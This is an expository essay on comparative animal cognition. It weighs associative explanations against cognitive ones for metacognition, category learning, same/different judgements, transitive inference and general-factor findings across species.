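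Tests with strangers reduce the role of previously learned pairings between faces and voices. *Horses Categorize Human Emotions Cross-Modally Based on Facial Expression and Non-Verbal Vocalizations* describes an experiment in which horses saw a joyful and an angry human face while hearing a joyful or an angry voice. Their looking depended on which face matched the voice. The faces and voices belonged to strangers and came from separate databases, so the horses could not have learned those particular combinations. They could still have learned from other people that angry faces go with angry voices, but this would be an association between categories, which is more than a link between two familiar cues.

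Researchers should also say in advance which direction they expect the effect to take. Horses that hear a man's or a woman's voice look more at the matching face, whereas horses that hear an adult's or a child's voice look longer at the face that does not match. Either pattern shows that they can tell a match from a mismatch, but a researcher who would accept either as a success has two chances of finding one.

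### Monitoring one's own uncertainty

In all these experiments, the animal compares its surroundings with what it expected. An animal might also keep track of how likely it is to be wrong. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. Buckner's eighth indicator covers expectations about the surroundings, so an animal could satisfy it without metacognition.

The best-known test gives the animal a way to decline a trial. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) revisits an experiment with a bottlenose dolphin called Natua that Smith and others published in 1995. Natua had to make one response to a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz and another to any lower tone. A third response, "uncertain", brought no reward but replaced the current trial with an easy one. He used it most for tones near 2,085 Hz, about the limit of his ability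 to tell a lower tone from the 2,100 Hz one. Observers who did not know which tone he had heard reported that he also swam more slowly and wavered more on these trials.

On the associative explanation, Natua had learned the value of each response. Suppose the easy trial that follows declining ends in a fish 95% of the time, and the delay reduces the fish's value by 30%. Declining is then worth about two-thirds of an immediate fish (0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67). An animal that had learned these values would answer whenever answering similar tones had earned a fish more than two-thirds of the time, and decline otherwise. It would decline mostly near the threshold, as Natua did, without knowing that it was uncertain. His wavering could come from two responses of nearly equal strength.

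Smith and colleagues reply that a tone at the threshold isn't a stimulus in the sense that associative theory requires. A tone of 2,085 Hz is a small fraction of a semitone below 2,100 Hz, and they doubt that any animal could recognise it as a separate kind of sound and attach a response to it. Uncertainty is a state of the listener, and they think resolving it takes a higher-level process.

This reply does not refute the best associative models. In those models, each position on an internal scale from low to high has its own response strengths, which reward and error adjust. The animal needs only a history of mistakes around the borderline tones, not a separate category for them. Smith and colleagues' better objection is that these models would also fit the choices of a human who was plainly aware of being unsure. Natua's pattern of choices therefore can't show whether metacognition is present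 or absent, even if an associative model fits it well.

Later experiments are more informative because they remove cues that the associative explanation relies on. In 2001 Robert Hampton let macaques choose whether to take a memory test after a delay. They declined far more often on trials where he had shown them nothing to remember, even when the delay was the same. Smith and others also found that monkeys used the uncertain response well without immediate feedback. The lack of feedback makes it harder for monkeys to associate the response with particular stimuli.

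In 2013 Smith and others gave macaques something to remember while the monkeys judged whether a box on a screen was sparsely or densely filled with dots. The memory load disrupted their use of the "uncertain" response, which let them decline a trial, but not their "sparse" and "dense" responses. This suggests that declining depends more on working memory, the short-term store that holds information in use, than judging density does. The result isn't conclusive, because a distracted animal might neglect the option that matters least to it.

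Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, describe a consensus that some species have a functional analogue of human metacognition. They take one side in the dispute, but Hampton's results make it unlikely that the monkeys relied only on an external cue. A defender of association can still say that a weak memory is an internal cue, and that the monkey has learned to decline the test when it occurs. On that account, the monkey's choice depends on the state of its own memory, so the disagreement is about how much more metacognition requires.

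Chimpanzees also behave differently when they have had to guess. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, hid food under one of two cups, let each chimpanzee choose, and then offered a smaller but certain reward in exchange for the chosen cup. The chimpanzees accepted more often if a barrier had blocked their view of where the food went. When they could not see, the number of possible hiding places also affected their choices. But chimpanzees can see both a barrier and an extra cup, and could have learned that these usually mean a lower chance of food.

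### Revising a choice when the evidence changes

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda keep track of why they expect something. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes, gave the chimpanzee a clue about one box and let it choose. The experimenter then gave a clue about the other box and let the chimpanzee choose again. A strong clue was seeing the food through a window, and a weak clue was hearing a rattle when the experimenter shook the box.

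The chimpanzees usually kept their first choice if it was based on the strong clue and changed it if it was based on the weak one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments of this kind with 15 chimpanzees, and a large and highly significant difference in both. But an animal that always goes to the box with the strongest clue would behave the same way without comparing reasons.

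Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes two further experiments that do little to exclude this account. In one, the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, and the chimpanzees chose a box with a weak clue over a box with none. Separate associative strengths would produce this too. In the other, a box that had already rattled either rattled again or made a new sound, as if more food had dropped into it. The chimpanzees changed their choices more often after the new sound. A rational animal should discount the repeated rattle because it adds little information, but the result could also arise because animals tend to respond less to repeated sounds, or because two different cues for food add up.

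The most important experiment weakened a clue after the chimpanzee had relied on it. In *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, Melis and Blakey (2025) explain why this is a harder test. Evidence can override a belief by supporting its opposite. If you think there are tomatoes in the pantry and find none, you can drop the belief without thinking about why you held it. Evidence can also undermine a belief by showing that its basis was poor, as when you learn your informant is unreliable. To respond sensibly to undermining evidence, you have to identify what the belief was based on and judge that this basis no longer supports it.

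The experimenters tested 22 chimpanzees with a visual clue and with a sound. After the first choice, they revealed something that either undermined the clue or left it intact.

| Original clue | Revealed object that undermined it | Revealed object that left it intact |
|---|---|---|
| Food seen through blurry glass | A screen with a picture of an apple on it | A transparent screen |
| A rattle from the box | A stone | A leaf |

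The chimpanzees were much more likely to switch boxes when the revealed object undermined the clue (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001). The effect did not differ detectably between sight and sound, though 22 animals may be too few to reveal a moderate difference.

The visual version has a simple explanation. Once the picture is in view, the chimpanzee can see that what looked like food is not food, so it only has to respond to what is in front of it. The version with sound is harder to explain this way, because the rattle had stopped by the time the experimenter revealed a stone or a leaf. The chimpanzee had to remember the sound and connect it with an object that could have made it. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that the chimpanzees were "keeping track" of the original information.

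A stone might also be a worse sign of food than a leaf because fruit grows among leaves. Researchers could check this by revealing the same stone after the chimpanzee has seen real food through a clear window. Chimpanzees should still tend to switch if the stone simply puts them off, but they should stay with the food they saw if the stone matters because it explains the rattle.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence metacognitively. Their result is strong evidence for a more limited claim, that chimpanzees remember the clue behind a choice and give up the choice when the clue turns out to have another cause. That resembles backward blocking, in which attributing the food to one cue leaves less reason to attribute it to another. A chimpanzee that reasons "the stone made the noise" could be thinking only about the box, not about its own evidence. Christopher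 Krupenye, an animal cognition researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the chimpanzees do reflect, but he told Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that he is agnostic about the content of that reflection.

Other species have done less well on a different test of undermining evidence. In *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025), Blakey and colleagues had two-year-old children, dogs and pigs watch two people indicate where a reward was. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that one person was always right and the other only half the time. When the two people later used a new action to indicate a location, neither the children nor the animals trusted the unreliable person less. The chimpanzees saw the stone directly, whereas these subjects had to work out from repeated disappointments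 that a person was unreliable, then apply this to a new action. The result therefore does not show that dogs and pigs lack an ability that chimpanzees have.

Evidence from other individuals has produced conflicting results in chimpanzees as well. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues in which chimpanzees and children saw two rewards, then saw them again through distorting lenses that sometimes contradicted the first view. When the two views conflicted, chimpanzees and five-year-olds peeked into the boxes before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. When a partner disagreed with their choice, children of both ages tended to check again, while the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

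The 2026 abstract reports a new experiment in which 22 chimpanzees seemed to take a competitor's evidence into account. Each chose one of two boxes, with or without evidence, and then saw the competitor choose the other. The chimpanzee could tell whether the competitor had evidence, even when it couldn't see what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it (p = 0.043). But both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's differ between these conditions, so a chimpanzee that keeps a well-supported choice and readily abandons a guess would produce the same difference even if it ignored what the competitor knew. The informative comparison is between trials in which the chimpanzee's own evidence is the same and only the competitor's differs.

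## Testing fast learning, categories and relations

Buckner's remaining four indicators are speed, class formation, higher-order and abstract learning, and monotonic integration. Researchers test all four by giving an animal practice on one set of problems and then changing the stimuli. If the animal has learned only about the original stimuli, the practice should help it little with the new ones. But an animal can sometimes carry over more than the researchers expected without grasping a rule or a relation. In the best associative explanations, researchers identify what it might have carried over.

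### Learning sets

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow published the classic test of fast learning. He gave monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects. Throughout a problem, the same object hid food, whichever side it was on. A monkey could only guess on the first trial, but it could use the result from the second trial onward.

*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems, which is barely better than guessing. On the last 112 problems, they were right more than 90% of the time. Harlow called this change the formation of a "learning set".

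The monkeys could not have improved by learning which features go with food, because a feature of the correct object in one problem might belong to the wrong object in the next. Getting used to the apparatus doesn't explain the improvement either, since monkeys in these experiments usually practice moving objects and collecting food a lot before the problems begin. The obvious explanation is that they learned a rule: stay with an object that brought food and switch if it didn't. According to Buckner, many psychologists for years considered learning sets the strongest evidence of cognition in animals.

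Medin proposed an explanation that doesn't require the monkey to learn a rule. In this account, the monkey has an expectation of reward for each of four things: the two objects, the left position and the right position. As it solves more problems, its expectation of food spreads from the old objects to new ones that resemble them. This expectation is equal for both new objects, so the monkey can't use it to tell which is correct, but it does draw the monkey's attention away from left and right. A single trial is then enough to make the monkey favor one object over the other.

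In a computer simulation, this model reproduced the monkeys' learning curves. It also reproduced the less obvious finding that monkeys do better on a problem early in training if their first guess was right, but later in training do better if it was wrong. The model's success depends on an assumption about attention, that once the monkey expects a lot from both objects, a small difference between them is enough to control its choice.

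If monkeys had learned the general rule, they should be able to use it in reversal learning too, since staying after a success and switching after a failure solves both tasks. Monkeys with a learning set find reversals easier, but the transfer is far from complete. Chimpanzees do better. Schusterman trained some on repeated reversals with just a few pairs of objects, and when he gave them new pairs they chose efficiently from the second trial. They had seen too few objects for a general expectation about objects to explain much of this, so the result suggests that they had learned a rule.

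Some monkeys may also have learned the rule. Riopelle gave five monkeys every pairing of four objects, with many reversals, and they immediately did very well on new objects. Monkeys that had 840 trials on only two problems did not. Experience with reversals may therefore matter more than the number of objects.

Fast learning is not diagnostic of cognition by itself, as conditioned taste aversion shows. Slow learning isn't either, because the test may not suit the animal's senses. Zentall (2023) notes in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* that rats improved very little over a series of problems with objects, but Slotnick and Katz found that they improved about as much as monkeys when the problems used smells. There is also no agreed standard for how fast learning must be to count as fast. Buckner remarks that sloths might simply take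 longer to think than hummingbirds. Improvement across problems is more informative than raw speed, because it compares an animal's performance with its own earlier performance.

### Generalisation gradients and categories

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones. If it is only generalising, its responses should fade gradually as new stimuli resemble the original less. If it has formed a category, it should respond about equally to all members and hardly at all to non-members. On a graph, the first pattern is a slope, and the second, which researchers call a rectangular gradient, is a plateau with a steep edge.

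Watanabe looked for this edge in pigeons. As Buckner describes the experiment, the birds learned to tell triangles from sets of three randomly placed lines. Pigeons trained on a single triangle responded less and less as the test pictures became less similar to it, while the responses of pigeons trained on many triangles dropped sharply at the boundary. With enough examples, the pigeons also learned to separate paintings by particular artists, such as Picasso and Van Gogh, and to tell food from non-food.

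However, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same difference between one triangle and many. Suppose a pigeon notices four equally salient features of a triangle: its closed three-cornered outline, its size, its tilt and its position. If the pigeon sees only one triangle, all four features predict food equally well, and each ends up with a strength of 25 out of the available 100. If it sees many triangles, whose sizes, tilts and positions vary in the same way as those of the unrewarded lines, only the outline predicts food, so it ends up with all 100.

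| Test picture | Strength after one triangle | Strength after many triangles |
|---|---|---|
| A trained triangle | 100 | 100 |
| A triangle with a new size | 75 | 100 |
| A triangle with a new size, tilt and position | 25 | 100 |
| Three separate lines with the trained size, tilt and position | 75 | 0 |

A simple associative learner therefore produces a slope in one case and a steep edge in the other, if it can perceive the outline. Paintings are harder because no single feature marks a Picasso, but a learner that adds up the strengths of many features, each slightly more common in Picassos, could still sort them well. A rectangular gradient shows that the animal is responding to what the category's members have in common, but not that it learned this by anything more than association.

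The food category is different because foods need not look alike. A pigeon might group them because each one reminds it of eating. Zentall describes a laboratory version of this, called acquired equivalence:

1. Pigeons learn to choose a large circle after either a red light or a vertical line, and a small circle after either a green light or a horizontal line.
2. They learn to choose a blue light after red and a white light after green.
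3. In the test, they see the lines again, but have to choose between blue and white.

The pigeons tend to choose blue after the vertical line and white after the horizontal one, without being trained to. This meets another of Buckner's conditions for a category, that what an animal learns about one member should spread to the others. Red lights and vertical lines look nothing alike, so perceptual similarity can't explain the choice.

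A chain of associations could explain the result Zentall reports. The pigeon has learned to associate both red and the vertical line with the large circle. While it is learning to choose blue after red, it may think of the large circle and link that to blue as well. The vertical line would then lead to blue by way of the circle. Buckner's condition is stricter than Zentall's result, because it requires learning to spread completely to other members of the category and not at all to similar non-members. A weak chain of memories would be more likely to produce a partial effect, so the size of the effect matters as well as its direction.

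### Analogies, and the concepts of same and different

One of the most ambitious tests of higher-order and abstract learning used analogies. David Premack and his colleagues gave a chimpanzee called Sarah problems such as "banana is to banana peel as orange is to what?", with a choice between orange peel and a peeled orange. In another problem, marked paper went with a marker, and Sarah had to decide whether a closed, painted can went with a paintbrush or a can opener. She did well on these problems, and also at judging whether two pairs of objects had the same relation or different ones.

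Sarah could not have solved these problems just by choosing something connected with the last object, because oranges go with both answers and so do cans. But the paint on the can might have reminded her of a paintbrush, and then she could have ignored the paper and the marker. To rule this out, an experimenter can keep the can and change the first pair. After a lock and a key, the right answer is the can opener, and an animal that ignores the first pair can't get both problems right. The judgements of same and different relations are harder to explain by association, because no single object is enough to identify the answer.

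Most research on relations uses simpler problems and relies on the transfer test, in which the new stimuli share the trained relation but look different. Buckner cites an experiment in which Cook and colleagues showed pigeons arrays of six icons, either all identical or with one different. After training, the pigeons could still tell the two kinds of array apart when every icon was new, so they had not memorised particular icons or arrays.

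But they may have responded to the amount of variety in the array. Mathematicians measure variety by entropy, which depends on the proportion, p, of the display that each kind of item makes up:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The result is in bits. A display of identical icons has no variety, and the figure rises as the items become more mixed.

| Display | Variety (bits) |
|---|---|
| Identical icons, however many | 0 |
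| Six icons, one of them different | 0.65 |
| Two different pictures | 1 |
| Six icons, all different | 2.58 |
| Sixteen icons, all different | 4 |

Variety doesn't depend on which icons are in the display, so a pigeon that responds to it will pass a transfer test. Zentall describes an experiment by Wasserman and colleagues that provides evidence that pigeons are sensitive to variety. The pigeons learned to peck on one side if all the icons in an array matched and on the other if all of them differed. When the researchers mixed matching and differing icons, the birds' choices changed gradually with the mixture. An animal with a strict concept of "all the same" should change its choice abruptly when one icon differs.

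Variety is a fairly abstract property, so a pigeon that tracks it has learned more than a link between one stimulus and one response. But the bird may only see that some displays look busier than others, without comparing the icons. Displays with very few items make this less likely. Katz and Wright showed pigeons one photograph and then a second. The bird had to peck the second photograph if the two matched, or a white square beside it if they didn't. The pigeons did very well with new photographs. They had no array to judge for busyness, though they might have responded to whether the second photograph seemed familiar from a moment before.

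Matching tasks control for variety better. Zentall and Hogan showed pigeons a sample, either a circle or a plus sign, and then let them choose between the two shapes. Some birds earned food by choosing the shape that matched the sample, and others by choosing the one that didn't. The full display always contained two of one shape and one of the other, so the birds could not use its variety to decide where to peck. The researchers then switched to red and green lights, keeping the rewarded relation the same for half of the birds and reversing it for the rest. The birds that kept the same relation learned faster. The earlier training may have helped them or hindered the others, but either would mean that the relation had carried over from shapes to colours.

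The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had suggested that pigeons solve such tasks without any concept of sameness, by learning a separate chain for each sample, such as pecking red after seeing red. A later experiment that Zentall describes tested this suggestion with four colours. One group had to choose the colour that matched the sample, and the other had to choose the colour that didn't. In the test, the researchers replaced one of the two options with a colour that the bird had never seen with that sample. If all the birds had learned chains from the sample to the correct option, replacing the correct option should have disturbed both groups most. The matching group had learned to choose the match, but the other group had learned to reject it, so the matching colour guided the choice in both groups.

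This counts against Skinner's chains, although a bird could have learned "after red, avoid red" separately for each colour. The experiment with shapes and lights makes such habits less plausible as a complete explanation, because habits tied to particular shapes would not carry over to colours. These results are good evidence that pigeons can use sameness as a cue. Sarah's problems also required her to compare one relation with another.

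### Transitive inference and value transfer

Monotonic integration means using an order to make new choices. It is usually tested with transitive inference. If Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, we can conclude that Alice is taller than Carol without seeing the two together.

With only three items, an animal could succeed without using the order, because the first item is always the right choice and the last is always wrong. Zentall explains how Bryant and Trabasso solved this problem in research with children. They used five items, and gave the children plenty of practice so that poor memory would not hide their ability to reason. In the version for animals, the experimenter trains four pairs:

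- A is correct and B is wrong.
- B is correct and C is wrong.
- C is correct and D is wrong.
- D is correct and E is wrong.

The animal then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. Each was correct in one of its trained pairs and wrong in the other. If the pairs appeared equally often, a learner that values each item by how often it was correct should have no preference. An animal that has put the items in order should choose B.

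McGonigle and Chalmers found that squirrel monkeys do choose B. Since then, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, researchers have reported some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species, including rats, pigeons, chicks and fish. Some researchers have suggested that the ability evolved to help animals keep track of who dominates whom, but Zentall doubts this, partly because pigeons pass the test easily even though they are not especially social.

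In 1991 von Fersen and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, value transfer. When two items appear together, the wrong one gains some value from the correct one. B has appeared with A, which is always correct, while D has appeared with C, which is correct only half the time. B should therefore gain more value than D.

Suppose each item gains 0.2 of the direct value of its rewarded partner. B then scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70, and D scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, so the animal should choose B. But C also scores 0.60, so the animal could not choose between C and D, a pair it has already learned. The tie disappears if each item gains 0.2 of its partner's total value, including what the partner has gained.

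| Item | Direct value | With transfer of direct value | With transfer of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The values in the last column follow the order of the series, so the learner will choose between B and D according to that order, even though it has never compared the two or represented the series as a whole.

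Zentall and Sherburne showed that value transfer happens. They trained pigeons with two separate pairs. In one, A always brought food and B never did. In the other, C brought food half the time and D never did. The pigeons later preferred B to D, though neither had brought them food. But transfer doesn't seem to fully explain transitive inference. Weaver and colleagues trained pigeons on a five-item series in which A and C brought food equally often, so B and D should have gained equal value from them, but the pigeons still preferred B.

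### What the animal's own choices add

Another associative explanation is that the animal tracks how often each choice is rewarded. B and D are the correct choice equally often, but the animal doesn't choose them equally often. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* reports that animals usually do better on the pairs at the ends of the series than on those in the middle. Suppose an animal gets 95 out of 100 trials right on each end pair and 80 out of 100 on each middle pair. It chooses B correctly 80 times and wrongly 5 times, so 94% of its choices of B are rewarded. It chooses D correctly 95 times and wrongly 20 times, so only 83% of its choices of D are rewarded. An animal that tracks these rates would prefer B without any transfer of value.

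The same figures show a weakness in this explanation. C is rewarded on 80% of choices, slightly less than D, so the animal should get the trained pair of C and D wrong. To account for the trained pairs, Wynne added a configural component to the Rescorla-Wagner model, which gives extra weight to items that have appeared together. Zentall judges that such models fit most of the published results reasonably well if the modeller chooses the right parameters. But a model that can be adjusted to each result afterwards has been tested less severely than one that predicted it.

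Some results do not clearly favor either side. In *Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference*, Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2023) rewarded the correct item in each pair 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, and did not find transitive inference. The animals could have been following rewards all along. But unreliable rewards also make the order of the items harder to discover, so an animal that reasons about order could fail too.

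People may not be using logic in this test either. Green and colleagues had adults learn the pairs by trial and error, without telling them that the items formed a series. The adults reliably preferred B to D, but this preference was not related to whether they had noticed the series. Choosing B is therefore weak evidence of conscious reasoning in any species.

Buckner gives the five-item test as an example of an "unmoored" test. Researchers chose it because it could distinguish reasoning about order from simple conditioning. After theorists added value transfer to the associative models, the test could no longer do this, and in Buckner's view passing it now establishes little. He thinks it is equally wrong to conclude from a modified model's success that transitive inference must be associative. Researchers would first have to show that the modification predicts something new, such as response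 times or the effects of brain damage.

### The symbolic distance effect

Response times and errors, as well as the choice between B and D, can help show how an animal reasons about the series. Zentall compares two possibilities. The animal might work through the trained pairs one by one, inferring that B beats D because B beats C and C beats D. Items further apart would then take more steps to compare and cause more errors. Alternatively, it might arrange the items in a mental line and check which one is nearer the correct end. Items further apart should then be easier to compare. Animals generally do find them easier, which favours the mental line. Researchers have found this pattern, called the symbolic distance effect, in humans, several other primates and members of the crow family.

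The effect does not rule out association, because items further apart in the series may also differ more in value. With five items, the choice between A and E is especially uninformative, since A is always correct and E never is. Six items allow a better comparison, of the pair B and D with the pair B and E. None of these items is at an end of the series, and B and E are one step further apart than B and D.

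With six items, the simple version of value transfer in the last column of the table gives B an advantage of 0.072 over D and 0.074 over E, so it predicts almost no difference between the two choices. But the rats tested by Van Elzakker, O'Reilly and Rudy preferred B to E much more strongly than they preferred B to D. The researchers argued that this counted against reasoning by rules, which they believed predicts no difference. Supporters of the mental line replied that they would expect choosing between B and E to be easier than choosing between B and D.

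Van Elzakker and colleagues then pointed to a result that the mental line doesn't explain so well. Their rats chose between B and E in the six-item series about as well as rats choose between B and D in a five-item series. If the whole line is 1 unit long, B and D are 0.5 apart with five items and 0.4 apart with six, while B and E are 0.6 apart with six. A supporter of the mental line has to explain why a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 affects the rats' performance a lot and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 hardly affects it. Van Elzakker and colleagues concede that with more training, rats would get better at choosing between B and D in the six-item series.

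*Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* adds results from four hens. All four chose correctly between B and E, two between B and D, and only one between C and E. If the hens arranged the items along a mental line, B and D should be as hard to choose between as C and E, because both pairs are two steps apart. Simple value transfer predicts that C and E will be the hardest pair, because their values differ by only 0.014, but it also predicts that the other two pairs will be equally easy. Four birds are too few to decide between these accounts, but the proportion of rewards for each item did not explain the choices of three of them.

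### The hippocampal model of Frank and colleagues

Buckner describes Frank, Rudy and O'Reilly's more detailed model of how rats make these choices. It is a computer simulation of a neural network, based on the anatomy of the hippocampus and the areas around it.

1. During training, item B is ambiguous, because it is wrong when it appears with A and correct when it appears with C.
2. The hippocampal part of the network forms a conjunctive representation of each pair, which is a configural representation of the two items together. This lets the network learn that B is wrong in one pair and correct in the other.
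3. Through these representations, some of an item's value passes to absent items that have appeared with it before.
4. The network keeps updating the values, which come to form a gradient from A down to the end of the series.
5. When it meets a new pair, it chooses the item with the higher value.

Frank and colleagues present the model as a deflationary explanation. The network chooses according to associative strength and contains no rule such as "if B beats C and C beats D, then B beats D". If rats choose the same way, their success is not evidence of logical inference.

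Buckner counts the same model as a description of cognition because it has to represent relations among stimuli to rank them, and he treats representing such relations as the mark of a cognitive process. The gradient it builds reflects the order of the items, so the network has a ranking without representing it explicitly. He also points out that the model depends on a brain region that researchers have linked to context sensitivity, inhibition and the combination of different senses. The model therefore predicts that an animal that passes this test will tend to show the other indicators too.

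The two sides mean different things by a deflationary explanation. Frank and colleagues deny that rats follow logical rules, and Buckner doesn't claim that they do. The model supports this denial if it describes real rats correctly. Buckner's claim is about what else the mechanism can do, and transitive inference alone cannot show that.

Conjunctive representations are also not enough to support Buckner's classification, because the single extra unit that can explain negative patterning in honeybees is itself a conjunctive representation. *Conjunctive representations in learning and memory*, which sets out the wider theory behind this kind of model, notes that even rats with damage to the hippocampus can learn some problems that require such representations. On this theory, the cortex can acquire them slowly over many experiences, while the hippocampus quickly learns the details of single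 experiences. Speed therefore matters here too, because rats that need hundreds of trials to learn the series might be relying on the slower system, which would leave Buckner's prediction about the other indicators with much less support. Testing the same rats for rapid learning about combinations, and for other indicators such as inhibition, would show whether the mechanism behind their choices is as flexible as he expects.

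## Checking whether the indicators occur together

Testing the same rats for several indicators would settle only one case. To support Buckner's claim that cognition is a natural kind, research must show more generally that the indicators occur together more often than chance would explain, and that a shared mechanism is the reason.

To show that the indicators reflect a single kind of process, researchers need evidence both that they occur together and that they share a mechanism. Most mammals can both see and hear, but eyes and ears work differently, and nobody regards seeing and hearing as a single kind of process. A brain region that contributed to all eight indicators would not make them a single kind either if animals often showed some without the others. Buckner accepts that the experiments behind his list provide little evidence that the indicators occur together, because most research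 groups specialise in one or two tests.

### Processes, individuals and species

Indicators can occur together in three ways. Species that show one indicator may tend to show the others. Individuals of one species that do well on one test may also do well on the rest. Or a single process in one animal may show several indicators at once, as when a rat's memory of a chamber forms quickly, combines sight with smell, and stops controlling its behaviour once the danger has passed.

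Buckner's theory is about kinds of process, so it requires the indicators to occur together within a process. Comparisons of individuals test this only indirectly. Nearly everyone can both see and hear, but people with sharp eyesight don't necessarily have sharp hearing. In the same way, every rat might have all eight indicators even if the rats that were best at one were only average at another. Weak correlations between individuals therefore don't refute the theory. Strong correlations don't prove it either, because a bold or hungry animal might do well on every test for reasons unrelated to cognition.

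*A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) points out another weakness of comparing species. Separate abilities may have evolved together because the same way of life favoured them all. Living in groups, for example, might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy.

The most direct test would be to check one learned behaviour for several indicators and then disable the suspected mechanism. If the indicators share that mechanism, they should weaken together while simple conditioning remains intact. Most of the evidence instead comes from comparing species or individuals.

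### Comparisons between species

Buckner relies on a 2008 review by Louis Lefebvre and Daniel Sol, who reported that tool use, innovation, imitation, speed of learning and reversal learning correlate across a variety of birds and mammals. He adds that separate abilities should compete for resources, so if cognition were not a kind, we would expect species good at one to be poor at another. Such negative correlations appear to be rare. This is weak support for a kind, because abilities that evolved together for separate reasons would also show few negative correlations. Only two of the five abilities in the review, learning speed and reversal learning, correspond directly to indicators on his list.

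Larger comparisons of primates seem to show a stronger pattern. Researchers often summarise what several scores have in common with a single quantity called a factor. Amici and colleagues report that one factor explained over 65% of the variation across abilities in Reader and colleagues' comparison of 62 species, and about 85% in Deaner and colleagues' comparison of 24 genera. However, *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) describes the 85% as the share of pairwise comparisons that the factor predicted correctly. If so, the result is less impressive, because guessing would get half of them right.

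Amici and colleagues analysed individual scores from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks covering inhibition, memory, keeping track of moved objects, and understanding support. General differences between species explained 17% of the variation, and differences specific to one kind of task explained another 17%. Seven species is a small sample, but the testing procedures were comparable. The larger comparisons combined results from many sources, so some of their apparent species differences may come from differences in method.

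### Test batteries within a species

To compare individuals, researchers give the same animals several tests. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At a correlation of 0.185, an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its score on another (0.185 squared).

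Other results seem much stronger. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that Matzel and colleagues repeatedly gave mice a battery of five learning tasks, and that a single factor explained 38–43% of the variation. In people, the figure is often about 40–50%, and psychologists call the factor *g*, for general intelligence.

These percentages are less different from Poirier's result than they look. Many studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. Even if five tasks had nothing in common, each would account for a fifth of the total. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation, r, the first component of a battery of k tasks explains this share:

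(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks, one component can explain 38% of the variance if the average correlation is only about 0.23, and 43% if it is about 0.29. Four tasks with the average correlation of 0.185 would produce a component that explains 39%. A "general factor" that explains about 40% of the variance can therefore be another way of describing weak correlations.

The features the tasks share also matter. Amici and colleagues object that nearly all the mouse tasks are spatial. Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice on six cognitive measures and found three separate components instead of one.

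A common factor can appear across tasks without anything cognitive in the narrow sense. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) taught young pheasants to find mealworms by colour, first with green and blue and later with yellow and pink, and reversed the rewarded colour each time. A single factor explained 36% of the variation among the 111 birds that completed all four tasks. The researchers call it *a* because every task tests associative learning. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the possibility that common factors in animal test batteries in general arise the same way.

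Flaim and Blaisdell chose more varied tasks for 22 pigeons. The birds learned arbitrary pairs of pictures, went through five colour reversals, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, and pecked a target as soon as it lit up. Not all the scores correlated positively, although the researchers had expected them to. Reaction time grouped with picture learning, and memory grouped with reversal learning. A component with a positive weight for every task appeared only when the researchers left out reaction time. Their reason for leaving it out was that they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. Even then, picture learning contributed little to the first component and dominated a second one.

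*Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) reports how wild magpies in Western Australia performed on three non-social tests and one social test. The non-social tests, which covered colour learning, spatial memory and choosing the larger amount of food, contributed strongly to the first component. The social test, in which the bird watched a person hide food, contributed mainly to a second. One social test is too few to show that magpies have a separate social ability, but an earlier set of tests with no social task had produced a single component that explained 64.6% of the variance.

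*Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* comes closer to Buckner's list, because it compares pheasants' inhibition with their learning. Birds with better inhibition were slightly worse at telling visual cues apart (r = −0.17) and slightly better on two spatial measures (r = 0.09 and 0.15). All three correlations are small enough to be due to chance.

| Battery | Share explained by first factor or component | Range of correlations | Average correlation |
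|---|---|---|---|
| Pheasants, four colour tasks | 36% | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 44% | −0.11 to 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Magpies, four tasks | 41% | −0.06 to 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Pheasants, inhibition and learning | 35% | −0.17 to 0.24 | 0.03 |

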